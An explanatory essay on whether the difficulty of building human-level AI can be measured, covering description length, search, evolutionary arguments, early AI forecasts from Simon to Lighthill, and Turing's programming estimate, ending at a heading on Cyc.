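# How hard is human-level intelligence? Whether the difficulty can be measured, and why estimates of the remaining distance differ

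## What it would mean to know how hard human-level intelligence is

Human-level artificial intelligence (human-level AI) means a machine that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks about as well as people can. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Since the 1950s researchers have tried to work out how far away such a machine is by estimating very different things: the speed of the brain, the length of the program required, the years that evolution took, and the number of ideas still missing. Each is an attempt to determine how hard the machine is to make, and it is not obvious that anyone can know that before making it.

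### The argument from the brain

Most discussions start from the fact that human intelligence exists. A brain is a physical object of finite size, it grows in a few years from a finite genome, and natural selection shaped that genome in a finite time. Unless the brain does something miraculous, human-level intelligence needs only finite resources. In 1976 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the problem to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. The philosopher David Chalmers later argued from the premises that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means and that, if evolution can do that, people can probably do it too, before long.

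The phrase "before long" matters a good deal. People often claim together that the difficulty is finite, that someone could know its size in advance, and that knowing its size would let us predict how long the work will take. The existence of the brain shows only that the difficulty is finite.

A finite program that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation, might still be impossible to build. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) describes such a program without relying on the brain as an example. Suppose nobody needs to exchange more than 10²⁰ bits with a stranger before deciding that the stranger has a mind. A finite table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, with a good reply next to each. A program could pass the test by looking up its replies in the table,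 but the table would be far too big for the observable universe.

A brain is much better evidence than the table, because it is small enough to fit inside a skull. We can learn something from it about the size of a working system and the resources needed to run one, but less about the resources needed to find one. The argument has a gap here, which Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine at length in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* They contrast two possibilities. In the first, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent creatures. In the second, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produces them. In both cases, everyone able to ask the question will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, so we can't tell from its success on Earth alone which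 case we are in.

Shulman and Bostrom find some value in the evidence, but how much depends on a dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. One rule, the Self-Indication Assumption, gives more weight to worlds with many observers, and so supports easy evolution almost regardless of the fossil record. Under the main rival rules, the answer depends on details such as when each step happened and which traits evolved more than once. Using those rules, they find that intelligence could still be exceedingly hard to evolve, although the record rules out many particular ways it could be hard. They think the argument should raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible. I think most readers would find that conclusion fair, but it is far from a measurement of the difficulty.

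### Four kinds of difficulty

People who ask how complex human-level intelligence is may mean any of four quantities. Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. Running speed is the number of operations a computer must do each second for the system to work at a useful pace, usually counted in FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Search effort is the computation or human work needed to find a working program. The fourth quantity is the human ideas and labour needed to build the system, which have no agreed unit.

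A system can be easy by one of these measures and prohibitively hard by another. Aaronson's table takes almost no computation to use, but no one could store it. He also reports the mathematician Gil Kalai's suggestion that an efficient program for passing the Turing test may exist but take exponential resources to find. In that case, a computer could simulate a brain, but people could never write the program.

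Ideas and the amount of search are harder to separate, because a good idea can replace a search. Aaronson's example is that 1,001 pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only 1,000 holes. A person sees this at once, but the standard logic-solving programs of 2011, given the same problem as a long formula, would try one placement after another for an exponential number of steps. For the same reason, the amount of search evolution did is hard to use as a guide to how much engineers will need. Shulman and Bostrom point out that inferring that engineers will produce intelligence because evolution did requires a separate premise about how clever engineers are, and that someone optimistic enough about engineers would not need the evolutionary argument.

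### Description length and its limits

Of the four, description length has the most exact definition. Take a universal machine U, which is a computer that can run any program. For a string of bits x,

K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop. It is usually called Kolmogorov complexity, after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov. A string of a million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 has a very short program, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself.

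Many different programs might reach human-level intelligence, so the relevant figure is the length of the shortest, which may be far below the description length of any actual brain. Legg (2018) gives a parallel in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* A sequence that repeats one random block of a million bits forever takes about a million bits to describe, but a tiny program can learn to predict it by detecting the repetition. Similarly, an adult's memories may account for much of the brain's description length, but a program able to learn would not need to contain them at the start.

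The figure also depends on the machine. If V is another universal machine of the standard kind, the two lengths differ by at most a constant:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The constant c is roughly the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other, and it is the same for every x. It hardly matters for very long strings, but it can determine the result for a single object. For example, one could design a machine with a finished AI program built in, which starts when the machine reads a single 1. On that machine, human-level AI has a description length of one bit. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, makes the related objection that under measures of intelligence based on Kolmogorov complexity, a suitable choice of machine can make any software agent count as optimal. A description length is therefore meaningful only on an ordinary machine chosen before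 looking at the answer.

Even then no general method can compute it. We can't simply run every program up to the length of x and keep the shortest one that prints x, because some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can always tell which. Vitányi (2020) explains in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* that we can instead run all the candidates for a limited number of steps, note the shortest one that prints x, and then repeat with a higher limit. The estimate falls until it reaches the true value, but in general nobody can tell whether it has reached it or how far it still has to fall.

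Any working program therefore sets an upper bound, so the first human-level AI will show that the shortest one is at most that long. But lower bounds can be proved only up to a limit. Gregory Chaitin proved that for any consistent system of mathematical axioms there is some number L such that the system cannot prove, of any particular string, that its description length exceeds L, even though this is true of all but finitely many strings. Suppose the system could prove this of some string. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one, and print the string. The program consists of a fixed part plus the few bits needed to write down L, so for a large enough L it would describe the string in fewer than L bits, contradicting the proof it found.

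Legg's paper shows how close one can get to a lower bound for intelligence, and why such a bound doesn't help much here. He considers predictors, programs that read a sequence bit by bit and guess the next bit. For any predictor, one can build a sequence that defeats it by always taking the opposite of its guess, and the program for that sequence is barely longer than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of description length up to n must itself be about n bits long. Legg adds that once n passes a threshold he puts on the order of 1,000, no proof within a given set of axioms can identify even one such predictor.

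That result depends on sequences that take extremely long to compute, which people can't predict either, so it doesn't establish a lower limit on the difficulty of human-level intelligence. Legg describes a single predictor of small, fixed length that learns every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce. However, it is very slow, because after n bits it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, which comes to about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps at only 100 bits.

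### Why a short program can be hard to find

A secret key shows that something short can take a very long search to find. Suppose a file opens only with a key of 256 random bits, which takes as much space to store as 32 letters of ordinary text. Each guess can be checked in a moment, but there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, so someone trying them one by one would need about 2²⁵⁵ guesses on average, or 6 × 10⁷⁶. At a billion billion guesses a second, that would take about 2 × 10⁵¹ years.

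An object can also have a huge description length and be easy to find. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a counting argument that fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. A million coin flips will therefore almost always produce a string with a huge description length, and this requires no search because almost any result would do.

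The key is an extreme case, though, because a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. If the lock instead clicked each time another bit, counting from the left, was correct, the searcher could settle the bits one by one. About 256 tries would then be enough to find a key of the same length.

Much of the disagreement about evolution is over whether partial progress towards a solution can be detected and built on. Aaronson uses this distinction against the creationist comparison of evolution to a tornado that assembles an aeroplane in a junkyard. The expected number of tornadoes needed grows exponentially with the number of parts, whereas simulated evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially, as a fixed power of the problem's size. He also says that theorists are nowhere near calculating whether four billion years is a reasonable time for a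 brain to evolve. Training a neural network also depends on detecting partial progress, because a computer adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to fit the data more closely. The success of this method is some evidence that small improvements can cover much of the distance to human-level intelligence, but it doesn't guarantee that they can cover the rest. Attempts to prove that the rest is intractable have their own difficulties.

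### The arithmetic of the remaining distance

Nearly every estimate of when human-level AI will arrive has the same form, whether or not its author writes it down:

years left = (amount required − amount in hand) ÷ progress per year

When progress multiplies, as it does with computer speed, the remaining distance can be measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating the nervous systems of a billion years of evolution in a single year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote managed 10¹⁶, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to improve by a factor of ten. At that rate, closing the gap of 15 to 28 orders of magnitude would take roughly 100 to 190 years.

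But engineers need not copy evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acted on things like immune systems, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody knows which. A reduction of 5 leaves about 70 to 150 years, while a reduction of 25 leaves 0 to 20. The estimate therefore depends more on the size of this unknown reduction than on the figures for insect brains and supercomputers, which can at least be checked.

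An estimator can often measure the amount already available, at least for computer speed or program size, and how fast it has grown, but has to assume how fast it will grow in the future. Nobody can observe the amount required until a machine reaches human-level intelligence, and even then they can observe only what that design took, which may be far more than the minimum. Better algorithms also lower the requirement, so an estimator who counts them as progress too may count the same gain twice.

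The sum can hardly begin for ideas and labour, because they have no unit of measurement. The formula also assumes that progress accumulates, but some searches give no partial results. For example, trying half the possible keys to a locked file without success leaves the file fully locked.

### Whose level?

None of these quantities has a value until someone defines "human" and "level". Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that people differ widely, and that there is no standard set of tasks, no agreed way to add up abilities and no fixed budget of resources for the comparison. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, imagines a company whose new human-level AI cannot multiply 317 by 913. The company defends the product by saying that most people can't either. Bennett sets the standard at a human scientist's ability to adapt, while Shulman and Bostrom require a system to match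 or exceed people in virtually all domains of interest.

The choice affects forecast dates and what we can conclude from the existence of the human brain. Yampolskiy notes that any one person learns only a small part of what people can do. A brain therefore shows that a machine as capable as one person is possible. The nearest precedent for a machine that equals the best physicist, best translator and best lawyer all at once is a large population of brains, together with all their years of schooling.

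## The forecasts of the first AI researchers, 1956 to 1973

The founders of artificial intelligence rarely defined the level they expected machines to reach, and they disagreed about the date more than their reputation suggests. Anyone who predicts human-level AI within a couple of decades is still likely to hear that leading researchers did the same in the 1960s and were wrong. How strong this objection is depends on what those researchers said and why they were wrong.

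### What they predicted

Researchers usually date the field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the participants, spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. The speech, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), contained four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and one would write music that critics took seriously. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs.

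Simon also said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. That last claim is the only one of the five about human-level AI, and he gave no date for it. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) quotes him warning his audience that he was making strong assertions with few working examples. His evidence included a theorem-proving program, a machine that played checkers fairly well, another that designed small electric motors, and a computer at the University of Illinois that composed counterpoint.

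In 1960 Simon made the most often quoted forecast, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that Simon then listed work people would keep, such as handling rough physical surroundings and serving customers face to face, and so finds it unclear whether Simon meant human-level AI at all. The context doesn't settle the matter, because Simon was applying the principle of comparative advantage. Under that principle people keep the jobs where machines are least far ahead, so they could still have work even if machines were better at everything.

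The mathematician I. J. Good gave more explicit dates and kept changing them. In 1959 he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. This estimate assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought likely. In 1962 he chose 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that the twentieth century would see an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses every person in every intellectual activity. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Between 1959 and 1970 his central date moved from 1979 to 1994, although his target had also become more demanding.

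Marvin Minsky, another of the founders, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

A bolder forecast often attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky had promised a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied it, reportedly in a long rebuttal at the time, and called the quotation "made up" in an interview published in 1997. Muehlhauser lists other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald", and he described the Stanford robot Shakey as nearly ready to explore the moon, when according to one historian it could barely navigate a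 straight corridor. Minsky later recalled that he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to 400 years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981.

The first survey of researchers found less optimism than these public statements suggest. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later. Well over half were too early, since the dates given by the first two groups had passed by 2022. But nearly three-quarters expected it to take more than 20 years, even at the end of a period now remembered for wild optimism. Michie does not seem to have asked how confident they were.

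The difference may arise partly because optimists are more inclined to publish. Muehlhauser notes that most early papers on AI contain no forecast, and suggests that sceptics had less motive to write one. In a *Letter to the Editor* (1958) about Simon and Newell's speech, the mathematician Richard Bellman jokingly advised anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet in their own time never to make negative predictions.

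### Chess and logic as samples of the mind

The forecasters had seen computers do a few things that people find intellectually hard, and they inferred from these how far away the rest of human intellectual ability was. This inference required those few things to be a fair sample of that ability. The AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck later recalled that the young scientists of the period thought anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. Many brilliant chess players are unremarkable at everything else, which was a reason to doubt this.

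Simon and Newell came close to seeing the difficulty. In their speech they called a problem ill-structured if its essential variables were words rather than numbers, if its goal was vague, or if no practical procedure existed for solving it, and said most of an executive's important decisions were of this kind. They thought programs using heuristics, or rules of thumb, were beginning to solve such problems. But the goal in chess and logic is exact. Success there was some evidence that computers could solve problems without a complete procedure, but hardly any evidence that they could solve problems with vague goals.

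The successes were also smaller than they looked. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a critique by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus for the RAND Corporation, examined them one at a time. Simon and Newell's Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems taken from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics, so the task had not needed anything much like human insight. Another program found a proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, and a leading scientist praised the proof as one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. The program's author, Herbert Gelernter, wrongly predicted in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years.

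Some people at the time judged these programs more soberly. J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) compared Gelernter's program with Brooklyn high school students, who worked at about the same pace and made similar mistakes. Licklider wrote that such programs rivalled people only "in restricted areas".

### Combinatorial explosion

Even inside those areas, the early methods often stopped working when the problem grew. A chess program that looks ahead has to consider each of its own moves, each reply to each of them, and so on. If there are b possible moves at every turn, the number of positions d turns ahead is

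positions = bᵈ

A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves per turn. The table shows what this means for a computer that examines a million positions a second, far more than any 1950s machine could.

| Turns ahead, counting both players | Positions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | about a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes |
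| 8 | 2.3 trillion | 26 days |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 87 years |

Researchers call this combinatorial explosion. If each turn offers b moves, a computer s times as fast can search only log s ÷ log b turns further. With 35 moves a turn, a thousandfold speed-up adds about two turns.

The remedy is to ignore most of the moves. If a program considers only the five best at each turn, the ten-turn search shrinks to about 10 million positions and takes ten seconds. But the program then needs a rule for picking those five. If the rule keeps the right move 95% of the time, it will keep all ten moves of the right line only about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Knowing what to ignore is a large part of a good player's skill, so the search still requires the judgement it was supposed to replace.

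The early chess programs performed about as this arithmetic suggests. The first, written at Los Alamos, beat a weak player in 1956 on a six-by-six board. In October 1960 the program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that the main improvement in nine years was that a machine now played poorly on a full-sized board. He noted that checkers programs had done better, and said chess was harder because it has more possible moves. The number of possibilities grows in the same way in theorem proving, where each step of a proof offers a choice of further steps.

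IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after Simon's speech rather than the ten he had predicted. The win brought machines nowhere near the rest of what Simon had described. The forecasters had underestimated how hard chess was, and had also expected too much else to follow once a computer could play it.

### What introspection did not show

Some founders also expected to learn quickly how people think. According to one account that Muehlhauser quotes, most of them at first regarded this as a minor problem that would take a matter of years. But people are unaware of most of what their brains do. Recognising a face or picking up a cup feels effortless, while a proof in logic feels like hard work, so people can easily underestimate how much the brain does in the first two tasks.

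For computers the order is often reversed. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who had also been at Dartmouth, said in 1961 that long numerical calculations were easy for computers, and that pattern recognition, judgement and insight were unusually hard. The best-known version of this observation is now called Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec wrote in the 1980s that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, but very little time to work on abstract reasoning, which we find difficult because we are not very good at it.

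Good had the same thought in 1962 and still forecast 1978. He argued that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, and so the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equivalent to a baby would then cost many times more to build, and one equivalent to Newton only slightly more than that. Like Moravec later, Good placed most of the difficulty in abilities that evolved before humans. His argument doesn't show how large that difficulty is, and his date seems to have rested on a guess that the lizard machine would take about 15 years to build.

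Machine translation ran into a related problem with common sense. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made famous the example "The box was in the pen", said of a child's toy box. A reader knows the pen must be a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens, but no dictionary or grammar supplies that fact. Researchers had built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and over the next ten years five US government agencies spent about $16 million on translation. Bar-Hillel thought the early researchers had misread their progress because they solved many problems quickly and saw only a "few" left, when the ones they had solved were the simplest. In 1966 an official committee reported that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none would soon, and the US government stopped paying for the work.

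This mistake could affect any estimate of the remaining distance based on the number of problems solved. If researchers solve the easy problems first, most of the work may remain after they have solved 90 out of 100.

### Dreyfus and Lighthill

Dreyfus thought these disappointments shared a pattern of early, dramatic success followed by unexpected difficulty. He argued that people, unlike the programs of the time, can stay vaguely aware of a whole situation while attending to part of it, tell the essential from the accidental, and tolerate ambiguity until the context resolves it. In his view, progress on tasks that depend on these abilities would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", for which the brain was the only model.

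He also denied that an early success must be a first step towards the goal. He compared researchers who assumed this to a man who climbs a tree and claims to have made progress towards reaching the moon. The man is closer, and he can report a greater height every day until he reaches the top of the tree. But he can't reach the moon by climbing, and he can't learn this from measuring his height. An article in *Fortune* in 1982 called the error the "first-step fallacy" and attributed the trouble researchers usually had with the second step to combinatorial explosion.

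Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of taking technical problems that Simon and Newell had reported in particular programs and declaring them obstacles to all possible programs. He also thought that what looked like stagnation was the field maturing. He compared it to aviation, where the first aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, but later engineers worked on specialised problems and might never build a plane themselves. His best argument was that even if the tasks were beyond the computers of the day, one could still ask what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do. He enjoyed adding that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while his paper was in press.

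Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's 1965 paper to be poorly argued, but after reading it he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. That seems fair, but Papert was right about digital computers. Shannon had suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns might need a machine in which no single component has a simple job and each function is spread over many parts. This describes modern neural networks well, and they run as programs on ordinary digital computers. Dreyfus was wrong to infer from the faults of existing methods that no method would work on a digital computer. As Muehlhauser notes, he often carelessly wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed in the style of the day.

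In 1973 James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, gave the British government a similar judgement. He named combinatorial explosion as a main reason for the field's disappointing results, and the government relied on his report when it ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The US defence research agency DARPA cut its funding at about the same time. Historians often call this the first "AI winter", although one of them, Nils Nilsson, regards 1975 as the start of a boom. Britain restored its funding in the 1980s.

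### How often researchers have cried wolf

Muehlhauser's study gives only limited support to the common view that experts have promised human-level AI every few years since 1956, which people take as a reason to trust today's forecasts no more than the earlier ones. He concludes that the hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate what the best-known forecasts implied. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive in the next couple of decades, partly because they remembered the earlier failures.

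The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied the rules of human specialists to one narrow task. One that configured orders for a computer manufacturer was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. But Muehlhauser found only three forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992 in a collection of published forecasts, and all three were extrapolated from computing power. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, while warning one another not to promise too much. So the failed forecasts of human-level AI came in one wave, largely from one small group.

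Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested predictions more systematically in *How We're Predicting AI*, using a database of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it, which Armstrong reduced to a single year by taking the middle of any range. Experts' dates often differed by 50 years or more. About a third of the expert predictions (21 of 62) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than non-experts, and that new predictions probably contained the same errors as old ones. They found little evidence for the popular idea that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

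The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person reached their prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Some people, including Good and Moravec, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding over how he had coded the data.

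Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them and found larger differences. Among people working on general intelligence, 54% had predicted it in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The samples are small, but enthusiasts for a project seem to give earlier dates for it.

The comparison with failed predictions is also flawed in a subtler way, because short-range predictions can fail sooner. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, illustrates this with an invented example in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. In a version of that example, equal numbers of people predicted in 1980, 1990 and 2000 that human-level AI was 10, 20 and 30 years away. By 2005, the failures would be the 10-year and 20-year predictions from 1980 and the 10-year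 predictions from 1990. Two-thirds of the failures would be 10-year predictions, compared with a third of all predictions. Failed predictions should therefore look shorter than the rest even if the way people make predictions never changes. If they look the same, as Armstrong and Sotala reported, the later predictions probably differ from the earlier ones.

Forecasts that cluster at around 20 years away, whenever they are made, are also weak evidence of faulty reasoning. Someone might believe that human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. Since 0.966²⁰ is about one half, that person's median date is 20 years away. If ten years pass without success, the median date is still 20 years away, and the person has made no error in reasoning, though they may be wrong about the 3.4%.

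### How much a few related forecasts can show

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* contains the 65 predictions left from the same collection after duplicates and doubtful entries were removed. Only six date from before 1980, and all six predicted human-level AI sooner than the whole set's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, which suggests that the early forecasters were unusually optimistic.

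But that calculation treats the six as independent, and the founders of AI knew one another and shared many assumptions. When Minsky gave his forecast in 1961, he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed with him. For n forecasts whose errors are all correlated to the same degree r, a standard formula gives the number of independent forecasts they are worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

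Nobody has measured r, the correlation between the errors in the founders' forecasts. If it were 0.8, six forecasts would provide only as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Most of the founders had probably made the same error about chess, so each additional forecast that shared it adds little information.

The 1972 survey is a larger sample and suggests the opposite. AI Impacts puts its median answer at 50 years, compared with the 20 to 40 years typical of surveys between 2005 and the mid-2010s. The comparison is rough because the questionnaire seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts also found that public statements tend to give dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. The early record is therefore a stronger reason to discount a founder's speech than to discount a survey.

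### Delay or wide error

Nearly all the early forecasts that we can check were too early, but this is weak grounds for adding years to new ones, for two reasons. First, until human-level AI exists, the only forecasts of its date that can be proved wrong are those that were too early, however good or bad the forecasters were. Second, a correction for delay needs a fairly stable ratio between predicted and actual times. Simon's chess forecast was out by a factor of four. Applying that factor to his 20 years for "any work that a man can do" would give a date of 2040, but there is no particular reason to expect the same factor to apply.

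Sceptics have made large errors in the other direction. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers could never translate well because translation needs intuition. Papert reports Dreyfus as saying that programs were already close to their limit in chess, translation and recognising faces. Computers now do all three. In 1969 Minsky and Papert, two of the field's leading optimists, proved that simple neural networks could not perform certain tasks. This helped to discourage work on neural networks, and funding for it soon dwindled to almost nothing. Larger networks of the same general kind are now the basis of most AI. Levermore (2023) found that more recent expert forecasts of particular abilities also missed in both directions, with progress since 2016 faster than predicted in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

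So the record is better evidence of wide error than of delay. In a later paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh drew a similar lesson from five cases, including the Dartmouth workshop and Dreyfus. They found experts generally overconfident and called for more uncertainty in predictions of every type. Licklider was an early exception. An Air Force study group expected machines to do little serious military thinking on their own before 1980, which left about 15 years for people and computers to work as partners, but Licklider wrote that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

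A forecast's margin of error should depend partly on the kind of work that remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which needs mainly labour and money, from insight, which needs an idea that nobody has had. Managers can often predict fairly well how long grind will take. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, even though they can state exactly what must be proved. If human-level AI also depends on new ideas, it is even harder to forecast, because forecasters can't say what those ideas are or how many there might be.

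## Counting the work left: Turing's program, Cyc and the missing ideas

If human-level AI needed only labour, someone could estimate the work by dividing the size of the finished program by the speed at which people write programs. Alan Turing made this calculation in 1950, several years before Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky made their forecasts. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat made a similar estimate for writing down human common sense, and then worked on that project, Cyc, for nearly forty years. Other researchers have thought that the field mainly lacks ideas, and a few have tried to count how many are missing.

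### Sixty programmers for fifty years

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questions. This is a much lower standard than human-level AI, because five minutes of typed conversation doesn't test most of what people can do.

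Turing thought the problem was mainly one of programming. He put the storage required at about 10⁹ binary digits, or bits, and said that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day. About sixty people working steadily for fifty years might therefore do the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". The sum is

10⁹ digits ÷ 1,000 digits a day = 1,000,000 days of work

Sixty people working for fifty years supply 3,000 years of work, so each would have to work 333 days a year to finish the job. At a more normal 250 working days a year, it would take eighty people. Turing's multiplication is close enough, because the error is much smaller than the uncertainty in the figures he started from.

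Turing reached 10⁹ bits by starting from estimates of the brain's storage, which ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the lower estimates and believed that only a very small fraction of the storage was used for the higher kinds of thinking, while most of it probably held visual memories. He had no measurements to support either step. If he had started from 10¹⁵ and taken a thousandth of that, he would have needed sixty thousand programmers. His only check was a comparison with the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which he put at 2 × 10⁹ bits, so he was in effect guessing that a convincing conversationalist needs about half as much stored material as an encyclopaedia.

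Turing's figure of a thousand digits a day had a better basis, since it was his own working speed. But it was the speed of one expert, and at least some of his programs were small. One he describes used only 1,000 units of storage. Large programs usually take longer per line, because the parts have to work together and somebody has to find the mistakes. Turing allowed no time for mistakes, although he admits elsewhere in the paper that machines often surprised him because he had calculated in a hurry.

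The calculation also works only if the sixty programmers know what to write, and this is its most serious gap. Someone copying out a finished program could keep up a thousand digits a day, but a programmer who doesn't know how people understand jokes can't start on that part of the program.

The hardware arrived roughly on schedule. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, and ordinary home computers had about that much memory by 2000, but nobody had written a program that could use it to play the game as well as Turing expected. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators in five-minute tests picked certain language models as the human more than half the time. Language models are neural networks whose adjustable parameters are set by training them to predict text, not written by hand. One of the models tested, Meta's Llama 3.1, has 405 billion parameters, which take up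 about 6.5 × 10¹² bits in their usual form. That is several thousand times Turing's figure, though a smaller system might also have done well.

### Turing's child machine

Turing remarked that a faster method than hiring the sixty programmers seemed desirable, and proposed one. He argued that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience, so programmers could try to write only the child's mind and then teach it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If he was right, the part that people had to write might be fairly short. He assumed, as a first approximation, that the teaching would take about as much work as bringing up a human child.

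Turing didn't expect anyone to design a good child machine at the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. He compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, which depends on random mutations, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would correct it.

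He also saw that the teaching method would limit how fast the machine could learn. A teacher who can only reward or punish the machine gives it at most about one bit of information each time. At that rate, filling a store of 10⁹ bits would take 10⁹ rewards and punishments, or one every second for nearly 32 years. So Turing wanted the machine to take instructions in a language as well. He had already taught a simple child machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

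The child machine probably makes the task much smaller, but it also leaves us without an estimate of the task's size. Turing didn't say how long the child's program would be (its description length) or how many designs the experimenter would have to try (the amount of search), and he had no way of measuring either. Modern machine learning is much closer to this plan than to writing the whole program by hand. People write a comparatively short program that carries out the training, and the training sets the parameters. Even if Turing's figure of 3,000 years of work had been right for a program written by hand, it would have been a poor guide to the work needed for a child machine.

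Turing left open how much to build into the child machine. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference built in, in which case definitions and propositions would fill most of its memory. Lenat later built something close to the second option on a very large scale.

### Cyc and its quarter of a million rules

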